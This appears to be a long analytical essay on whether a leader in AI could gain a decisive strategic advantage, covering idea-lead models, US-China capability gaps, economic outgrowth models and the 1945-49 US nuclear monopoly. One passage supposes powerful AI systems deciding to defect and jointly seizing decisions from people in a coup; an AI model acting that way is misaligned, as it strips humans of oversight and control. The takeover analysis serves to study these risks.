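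Real projects learn a great deal from published work. Suppose the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself. Then most of its acceleration comes from public ideas, which speed up the runner-up equally. At the faster pace, the leader might gain 90 public ideas a year and 10 of its own, while the runner-up gains the same 90 and finds 9. After three years the lead has grown from 30 ideas to 33, but the runner-up needs only four months to gain 33 ideas. The leader has lost most of its three-year lead, even though no one stole its ideas.

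A commenter then asked whether the ability to take over would not depend on the ideas lead. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He admitted that his model was a bit "janky", because it assumed that power comes from clock time and also that the clock time required shrinks as progress speeds up. His own figures suggest that the commenter had a point:

| Discoveries per year | What a 30-idea lead is worth | Lead needed to take over |
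|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years, or 300 ideas |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years, or 300 ideas |
| 1,000 | 0.03 years (11 days) | 0.3 years, or 300 ideas |

On these assumptions, a leader needs a hoard of 300 ideas, however fast progress is. Measuring the lead in ideas removes the impression that acceleration destroys it, but the argument still fails because a leader with 30 ideas needs ten times as many. Kokotajlo made the same comparison in clock time, writing that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

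Whether a leader could get a decisive strategic advantage depends mostly on its share of the research. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. Suppose the company keeps all its discoveries secret and its rivals publish all of theirs. If the field makes 100 discoveries a year, the company's lead grows by 30 a year, so it takes nine years to grow from 30 discoveries to 300. At 1,000 discoveries a year, it takes about eleven months. A 30 per cent share might therefore be enough in a takeoff near the fast end of the range, but it looks too small near the slow end.

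Counting ideas also treats them all as equal. Another commenter distinguished a broad advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a tall one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. A project that was average at everything except disabling other countries' weapons might need far fewer than 300 ideas. The commenter also expected projects to pursue different capabilities, each with its own easy early discoveries, so the projects would be less likely to end up evenly matched.

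Kokotajlo still defended his claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during a gradual takeoff and that technological leads of this length are fairly common, but he withdrew his reasons for expecting the leader to keep such a lead. A commenter thought the central conclusion still held because a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion, because a strong automatic force makes dominance less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still thought dominance was "probably" more likely than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology.

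Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano had disagreed less than he thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo had imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it, using lobbying and activism with AI's help and perhaps some dirty tricks. If that can happen, a company needs to be ahead only of whatever protects one government from capture, not of the whole world, and capturing that government would give it control of an army.

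### Points of no return

By the time of the retraction, Kokotajlo had largely stopped asking when someone could take over the world and begun asking when it would be too late to prevent a bad outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) defines a point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risks lose the ability to reduce them significantly. This matters for career planning, because if a student needs six years to qualify for influential work, that work may no longer make a difference by then.

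This day might come before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage. In one of the essay's examples, a project has built a superhuman AI and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other projects will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The outcome is already settled, even though no AI is in charge and one might take years to conquer anything. In another example, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise, and it has made politics so tribal that governments will not take the risks seriously.

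The point of no return can also come after a country becomes able to take over the world. If the country hesitates, foreigners and its own citizens could no longer stop it by force, but they may still be able to influence what it does until it makes up its mind.

Critics objected that a point of no return, unlike a takeover, depends on who is trying to act and what they can do. The last moment at which someone can catch a falling ball in a net depends on how strong the net is, so they can't use that moment to decide how strong a net to buy. Similarly, the last chance to prevent an AI disaster may come later for a president than for a graduate student.

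People may also lose influence gradually rather than on a single day. One critic thought that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, with some of it occurring when OpenAI was founded and some when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not drop everything in 1960 to work on controlling intelligent machines. Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the term relative to the influence people have now, so it refers to the time when most of that remaining influence disappears. The essay also allows that control might be lost over several years. This makes the idea consistent, but it no longer identifies a date that everyone could agree on.

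Kokotajlo had also changed his mind about which disaster was most likely. He now imagined powerful AI systems deciding it was time to defect and forming a coalition in which they, not people, made the decisions. He compared this to a coup. If systems from several companies took part, no company would need to be ahead of the others, so a world of evenly matched projects would be no safer from such a coup.

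### How large the gaps are now

Recent estimates mostly put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

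The leading American companies were closer to each other. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 154, 152 and 150, with overlapping margins of error. The highest scores had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the four-point gap between first and third place equaled about three and a half months of progress.

A gap in points is a little like an ideas lead, and the same gap can correspond to different amounts of time. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag was four months. The timing of releases may explain part of the difference, but a shorter lag is what one would expect if the whole field had sped up.

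How far behind a model looks also depends on the test. GLM-5.3, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in August 2026, is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. But it completed only three of 13 complex attacks set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment.

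The gap looks even smaller in percentage terms. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis which found that in October 2026 the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. Such figures are hard to convert into a lead in time because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. A difference of two points could represent a week's work or a year's.

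Chinese laboratories may not keep up with American ones. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September, after several American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Two reasons were export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

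So far, greater resources have not produced a lasting lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted more than ten times the private investment in 2024, yet the gap in capability did not last. One reason is that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) between November 2022 and October 2024. Followers could therefore match the leader's earlier results for much less than the leader had spent.

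Competition on public tests may also push developers together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. The study relates each new model's score in a capability to the developer's previous score and to the best rival's. Each extra point on the previous model predicts only 0.36 of a point on the new one, so both strengths and weaknesses tend to fade. A higher rival score does not predict a higher score for the new model. Developers therefore seem to catch up because the easiest gains are where they are weakest, not because they learn from rivals. These findings cover only abilities that leaderboards measure, which might not include a capability that would help someone take over the world.

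Whether leads of this size would be decisive depends on the speed of the takeoff. By Kokotajlo's original conversion, seven months would match thirty years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress were about fifty times faster than it was then. In Bostrom's example, any lead over three months would leave the follower short of the crossover point. Leads of four to nine months exceed that threshold, but the two or three months that The Cipher Brief gives the United States do not. The example would apply only if the lead lasted until the takeoff began and the final stage took three months, and nobody knows how long that stage would take.

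Published comparisons can also miss the most important lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Mythos. If the leading companies kept their progress secret, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the real gap could grow while the public one stayed the same, much as Britain's lead in cryptography grew out of public view.

The share of progress that companies can hoard may be growing too. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that American and Chinese laboratories use largely the same internet text for initial training, called pre-training, while later training depends more on specialized data. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this later stage took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. In Kokotajlo's analogy,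 less of the leader's acceleration would then come from the wind.

Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Amodei had written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and several people wanted stricter export controls to increase that lead, but nobody had a clear answer about how large it would have to be. Qian thinks this is because the answer depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening China seems, and that China seems threatening partly because of advantages, such as in electricity and talent, that matter less to frontier AI than people assume. A government that judged its position this way could have a decisive strategic advantage for some time and still race as if it were about to lose.

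## Models of one country outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also get ahead of everyone else by growing its economy faster. Soldiers, weapons and data centers cost money, so a country that produced nearly all of the world's output could probably afford to overpower the rest. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could reach that position without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and calls his conclusions tentative. He makes two arguments, one about accelerating growth and the other about resources in space.

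### How a small lead could grow

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay constant. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one, it will still be eight times as large after a century of such growth. A country that stays a fixed number of years ahead of its rival therefore stays larger by a fixed ratio. With a doubling time of 30 years, a one-year lead makes a country about 2.3 per cent larger.

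Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, because more output would then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he similarly attributed the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years to labor, capital and technology all increasing as output rose. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

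In a simple model of accelerating growth, the increase in output is proportional to the square of output:

dY/dt = kY²

Here, *Y* is output and *k* is a constant. The percentage growth rate is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The solution is

Y = 1 / (k(T − t))

where *T* is the date on which the formula gives infinite output. Now put a follower on the same curve, one year behind, so that its *T* comes a year later. When the leader has *s* years left, the follower has *s* + 1, and the leader's output is (*s* + 1)/*s* times the follower's.

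| Years before the leader's T | Time to the leader's next doubling | Leader's output divided by follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 18 days | 11 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 44 hours | 101 | 99% |

The follower is never more than a year behind, but a year of growth becomes worth more and more.

Davidson reaches 99 per cent with a slightly different calculation. An economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3 per cent growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large. This requires growth to continue at that pace for 14 years. On the curve above, a leader 14 years ahead would be just 4.5 times as large when its doubling time first fell to two years. It would not be 128 times as large until its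 doubling time had fallen to about three weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

### Where the formula stops working

No economy can produce an infinite amount. Factories take time to build, and robots need metal, energy and somewhere to stand.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula of almost the same form to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The typical error was about 7 per cent, and the formula gave an infinite population around 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, and world population is now a little over eight billion. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster never believed that population would become infinite and used the equation to draw attention to population growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and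 CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that population followed such a curve from about 1700 to 2000. A formula of this kind can therefore fit three centuries of data and still fail to predict what comes next.

The leader's advantage depends on how large the gap has become when growth hits a limit. Suppose the leader in the table stops growing 0.01 years before its *T*, when it has 99 per cent of the two countries' output. If the follower stays on its curve, it will catch up a year later. The leader would have more than 90 per cent for about eleven months of that year. That might be long enough to use the advantage, but it would not make the advantage permanent.

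The limits might also take effect much sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions skeptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

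### Getting past half of world output

The calculation assumes each country grows alone. In practice countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, they would grow faster and the American share would shrink toward zero. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

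Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. His notes put Britain's share at 1 per cent in 1500 and 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. China's ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries, started from almost nothing and ended far short of half. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster, because they can reinvest more of their output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

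Even a country with more than half of world output would lose a lot if it stopped trading. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its output then doubled every year, it would be back to its old level in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

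A coalition would have the same problem as Bostrom's hundred conspirators, since its larger part could later break away and outgrow the rest. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and that a single country has a government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. A government seems more dependable than an ideology, so a large country would have some advantage over a coalition of the same size.

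Davidson also considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires a trillion dollars' worth of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company would outgrow the rest of the world, and expects the company's own government to have strong reasons to intervene.

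### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson's main doubt is about diffusion, the spread of technology from the country that invents it to others. Followers can copy instead of inventing, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. A rival can take apart a chip or a robot, or train its own AI on the outputs of one it rents. Rivals can also learn from announcements. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing per answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

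If the United States led in AI, its companies would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson expects American AI to teach workers in places like Germany to build advanced robots in existing factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. Each sale would enrich the American seller, but it would also teach Germans how to make the technology and so reduce the American share of future output. The US government would have to ban many profitable sales to increase that share, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

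He therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doubts that the United States would make such an effort against everyone, since it would mean shutting out other democracies. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also do it, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

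Kokotajlo disagreed in a comment because he thinks technology spreads between countries at human speed. If one country progressed 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as usual to take apart its products and work out how to make them. By then the products would probably be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AIs did all the secret work, because there would be nobody to recruit. Kokotajlo thought that China, or maybe even Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

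Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier has the same kind of help and starts with more clues. But Kokotajlo was imagining that only one country had superintelligence, while Davidson was imagining that China was six months behind and Europe used both American and Chinese AI. Kokotajlo answered that six months could still mean a hundredfold difference in the speed of research. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but noted that AI software might stop improving while industry still had years of growth ahead, in which case followers would get equally good AI in time to catch up.

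Their disagreement depends largely on how quickly robots and factories can multiply. A six-month lead makes the leader's industry about 1.4 times as large as an otherwise equal rival's if robots and factories double every year, and 64 times as large if they double every month. Davidson's objection has more force with yearly doubling, because followers have years to learn from what the leader sells. His objection resembles the problem with Kokotajlo's earlier model of ideas, in which published discoveries sped up the runner-up as well as the leader.

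### RAND's model of lasting dominance

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time with any feasible policy.

The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*) and how much hardware they have to run it. The gaps are in logarithms, so zero means equality. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the equations are:

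dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = rx + cz

If *a* and *c* are negative, each gap tends to shrink by itself as the follower catches up. The other two terms counteract this, because using AI widely helps improve it (*b*) and better AI is used more widely (*r*). The lead fades if *a* + *c* is negative and *ac* is greater than *br*.

For example, let *a* and *c* both be −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by nearly a fifth every year. Their product is 0.04. If *b* and *r* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower keeps copying. A lead can also grow because the richer bloc spends its extra income on hardware. If *a* is positive, better AI directly speeds up further AI development, and the system always diverges.

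Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. About a fifth returned to equality. About half reached a hundredfold gap in income per person within 20 years, and that share was larger when the head start lasted longer or investment responded faster.

| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
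| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining simulations the lead was self-reinforcing but small. After 20 years, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

These percentages are not probabilities of dominance, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations had self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had such progress. The more informative result is that 82 simulations reached that gap without it, nearly all through investment in hardware. These took a median of about 14.5 years, compared with about 10 for the others, according to Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labor and reliably does what its operators want.

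A country's share of world output depends on its population as well as its income per person. If two blocs had equal populations, a hundredfold gap in income per person would give the richer one about 99 per cent of output. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so the same gap between it and the rest of the world would give it about 81 per cent.

Sytsma treats the speed of diffusion as fixed, whereas Davidson's leader can slow it by restricting sales. Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower began restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Starting the restrictions earlier generally helped more than making them stronger.

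### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could capture all the sun's energy, and had enough raw materials, might increase its output a billionfold. If every country claimed energy in proportion to its economy, their shares of output would not change. But Davidson points out that a country with 90 per cent of world output could make its position permanent this way, since it would still own 90 per cent of the energy after others had caught up technologically. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 per cent might end up with more than 99 per cent. He leaves open whether that is possible. *How to make the future better* also warns that claiming these resources could let one country or company dominate the rest without military action.

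A leading country's claim to the sun's energy would last only if other countries respected it. If it kept every other country away from that energy, it would be deciding who gets which territory, which is one of Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls.

### Choosing to get the advantage

If Davidson is right, a country is unlikely to outgrow the world by accident, because its government would have to forbid profitable sales for years and police its own companies. The government could show restraint by letting those companies sell, much earlier than an actor that already has a decisive strategic advantage could. A government that enforced such a ban for years would probably want something from the result, though perhaps only safety from authoritarian rivals. On Kokotajlo's view, a country might get the same advantage just by growing and trading very fast, which would reveal much less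 about its intentions.

Preventing diffusion begins to look like a singleton's enforcement when the rules bind other countries. A ban on selling robots abroad binds only the leader's own companies, and other countries can still invent their own robots. If the leader also forces ASML to stop supplying other countries, or sabotages laboratories that come close to matching its technology, it is enforcing a rule on others to protect its lead. An export ban could easily lead to this kind of enforcement, because the ban becomes less useful as foreigners learn to make the banned product. The leader might therefore start acting like a singleton when it had 60 per cent of world output and could not yet defeat everyone else.

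Producing a very large share of the world's output is not the same as ruling the world. New Zealand produces well under 1 per cent of the world's output and governs itself. If one country's share grew to 99 per cent, the others might be no poorer than now, and they would still have their own courts, taxes and armies. Davidson observes that Germany could tax American companies' factories on German soil. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance", and that turning it into political or military power would depend on institutions, deterrence and choice.

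Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more direct route, in which the first project to build AGI gets so far ahead in capability that it becomes a de facto world government. That argument depends on who controls the most capable AI, not on their share of output. A country that was merely rich would have to do more before other governments took its orders, such as build an overwhelming army or threaten to stop supplying the robots that everyone depended on.

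## Historical cases of predominance without world rule

The United States has twice been far stronger than any other country. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had atomic bombs, and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 it had no military equal. It did not rule the world either time. Whether that counts as restraint depends on whether it could have taken over. Historians can judge this in fair detail for the nuclear monopoly, using declassified records.

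### Bombs and bombers, 1945 to 1949

Bostrom wrote only that the United States might have had a decisive military advantage during its nuclear monopoly, or might have been able to get one. The first possibility depends on the bombs and aircraft that existed at the time, and the second on what American factories could have built in an all-out effort.

Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the United States had five, fifty or five hundred atomic bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government did not release official stockpile figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

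Published counts of the US nuclear stockpile still differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it at 56 bombs in January 1949, about half the figure Gartner gives for 1948 in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. In the spring of 1947, the United States probably had parts for only about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

Only specially modified bombers could carry these weapons. Battle's account of the early years of Strategic Air Command, the air arm's long-range bomber force, puts the number of such bombers at 22 in 1947. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives a figure of more than 120 by January 1949.

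| Year | Bombs, by Gartner's count | Other counts of bombs | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | | 46 at the end of the war |
| 1946 | 11 | | 23 at the end of the year |
| 1947 | 32 | Parts for about 7 in spring | 22 |
| 1948 | 110 | 56 in January 1949 | More than 120 in January 1949 |
| 1949 | 235 | | |

The United States could have done even less at short notice than these numbers suggest. In 1947 Strategic Air Command had half its manpower and no access to the bombs. Specialist teams had to assemble each weapon, and in January 1949 there were six teams.

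The rest of the air arm was largely unable to operate. *Building a Strategic Air Force*, an official history (Moody 1995), reports that the army shrank by more than a million people in October 1945 and by more than a million again in November. A year after the fighting stopped, the number of qualified maintenance workers in the air forces had fallen from 350,000 to 30,000, and only 18 per cent of aircraft were ready for operations. When the War Department tried to slow the departures, troops demonstrated from Manila to Frankfurt.

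The bombers also needed bases within reach of Soviet targets. A plan to station five groups of heavy bombers in Europe stalled because the crews kept going home. Denmark and Norway feared that if they allowed American bases, the Soviet Union would demand bases too, and France was just as reluctant. The intercontinental B-36 was not fully in service until 1951. The American advantage therefore depended partly on permission from governments that the United States was supposedly able to dominate.

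In September 1945, US air planners estimated that they would need at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, to attack any other power or combination of powers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this excessive. But if the planners were right, the United States did not have enough bombs until 1949, even by Gartner's count. It is also much harder to dominate all other powers than to attack them.

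A board under General Carl Spaatz concluded that October that the atomic bomb had not changed the basic idea of an air offensive and was "an additional weapon". It expected atomic bombs to remain scarce, heavy and expensive, and thought attackers might also have to use ordinary bombs, partly to get the atomic ones through.

### What the Harmon committee expected

By 1949 the American military had a plan for atomic war, called Trojan, that assumed the Soviet Union had started the fighting. Over about 30 days, bombers would attack 70 Soviet cities, mainly with atomic bombs. If the magazine's count is right, the plan targeted more cities than the United States had atomic bombs in January 1949.

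The secretary of defense had asked what such an attack would achieve. A committee of six officers, two from each service, answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff by Harmon, Rice and colleagues. The committee assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, because a separate study was examining how many bombers would get through.

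They estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. They expected that bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the population, and that it would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. That seems plausible, since the country had just come through a war that killed more than 20 million of its people.

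The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later, mainly because the bombing would severely damage oil refining and leave it short of fuel. Intelligence analysts had listed areas the army might overrun in the first 90 days of a war, including Western Europe, Scandinavia and most of Italy, Turkey and the Middle East. But they left the atomic attack out of their estimate because nobody had told them how large an attack to expect.

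Harmon and colleagues considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly. They called the advantages of using it early "transcending" and wanted the air force to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible, but they thought it would work only as part of a larger campaign. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they doubted that anyone could predict the psychological effects and pointed out that some industries, such as oil, would suffer much more than the average.

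The committee may have been too pessimistic. The services were competing for money, which gave army and navy officers a reason to doubt that bombers alone could win a war. But the assumption that every bomb would arrive strongly favored the bombers.

It seems unlikely, then, that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage during its nuclear monopoly. It could have hurt the Soviet Union badly without suffering similar damage at home. But to take over the world, it would have had to defeat the Soviet army on the ground, probably after losing most of Europe, and then control an enormous hostile country.

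The case that the United States could have obtained such an advantage is stronger. Gartner counts 32 American bombs in 1947 and 369 in 1950, even though defense budgets were tight in those years. An all-out effort that began in 1945 might have produced hundreds of bombs, and the aircraft to carry them, before the first Soviet test. If so, the United States held back mainly from building an overwhelming force, not from using one. Few people would have described this as giving up the chance to rule the world, since voters wanted the soldiers home and lower taxes.

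### Proposals to threaten war

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War and would later campaign against nuclear weapons. Twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Russell (1945) considered in *The Bomb and Civilization* whether the American government might set up a world government by force, though he did not expect it to.

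In a more definite proposal that October, he called for the United States to lead a confederation of countries and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet government still refused after time to consider, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Once the Soviet Union had joined or lost, a few atomic bombs could quickly end any later war. The confederation would then have been a singleton, since nobody could have challenged it successfully.

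After the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, Russell wanted the countries that favored control to threaten war unless the Soviets accepted inspections. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949 that Russell proposed this kind of pressure.

Scholars still argue about whether Bertrand Russell was advocating preventive war, which means starting a war because you think one is inevitable and would rather fight it now. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to use a threat to avoid a war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, rather than to a prosecutor who demands it after the verdict.

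The dispute is partly about what people remember. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, heard Russell speak at his school and recalled him calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, answered that Lawson had forgotten that Russell called for an attack only if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy. Lawson replied that Russell had expected it to persist.

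How much the condition matters depends on how likely the threat was to work. In 1947 Russell thought it highly probable that the Soviet government would give way. In a May 1948 letter to an American correspondent, he wrote that he no longer thought the Russians would yield without war (Russell 1948). Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could keep the Soviet army from reaching the Straits of Dover. He expected it to send nearly all educated Western Europeans to labor camps, where most would die. He thought America would win in the end and that the war would be worth fighting even so, because it would wipe out communism and establish a world government. But he hoped it could wait until Western Europe was easier to defend.

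Blitz's defense is fairly convincing for the public speeches but much less so for this letter. Someone who makes a threat while sure that it will fail must be prepared to carry it out. Russell later gave different accounts. According to Hayhurst, he called the proposal the worst thing he had ever said. But The Spectator (1996) reported that when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

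The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who helped shape American nuclear strategy, attached no conditions to his support for preventive war. His best-known remark is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces it to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's 1957 obituary of him in *Life* magazine, so von Neumann had no chance to correct or explain it. The quote is good evidence that people knew him as a supporter of preventive war, but weaker evidence of what he advised during the American nuclear monopoly. His enthusiasm may have been brief, since Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove* calls it "transitory".

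The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Russell apparently never answered, gave a reason to doubt that threats would work even on a Soviet government that preferred to avoid war. He warned in 1947 that tactless threats could put the Kremlin in a position where it could not back down, even if it saw that backing down was sensible. He recommended patient containment because he thought Soviet leaders expected to win in the long run and felt no need to hurry.

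### The Baruch plan

The other route to a singleton was by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States on a United Nations commission, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946). It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities worldwide and to inspect and license the others. The Authority would have controlled uranium and thorium supplies, and only it could have done research on atomic explosives. Its plants and stockpiles would have been spread across many countries so that no country had them all.

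Baruch thought the plan depended on punishing violators. Each of the five great powers could veto action by the United Nations, and he wanted no veto to protect a country that broke the atomic rules. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, so there would be no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls and punishments were working.

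If the Baruch Plan had succeeded, one agency would have decided who could work with atomic explosives, under a rule that bound every country. That comes close to a singleton, if a singleton is defined by enforcement, and the United States would have created it by giving up its own advantage. Enforcement was the plan's weak point, because the Authority Baruch described had plants, inspectors and the best scientific knowledge, but no army. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have required the other members to fight that country.

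Albert Einstein preferred to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to go ahead without it but let it join later. This plan avoided threatening anyone, but until the Soviet Union joined, the result would have been a large alliance rather than a world government.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes the Soviet response. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal. The Soviets wanted to ban atomic weapons first, and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the American plan as a way to preserve the US monopoly. When a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose any verification, Stalin approved a proposal for inspections within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

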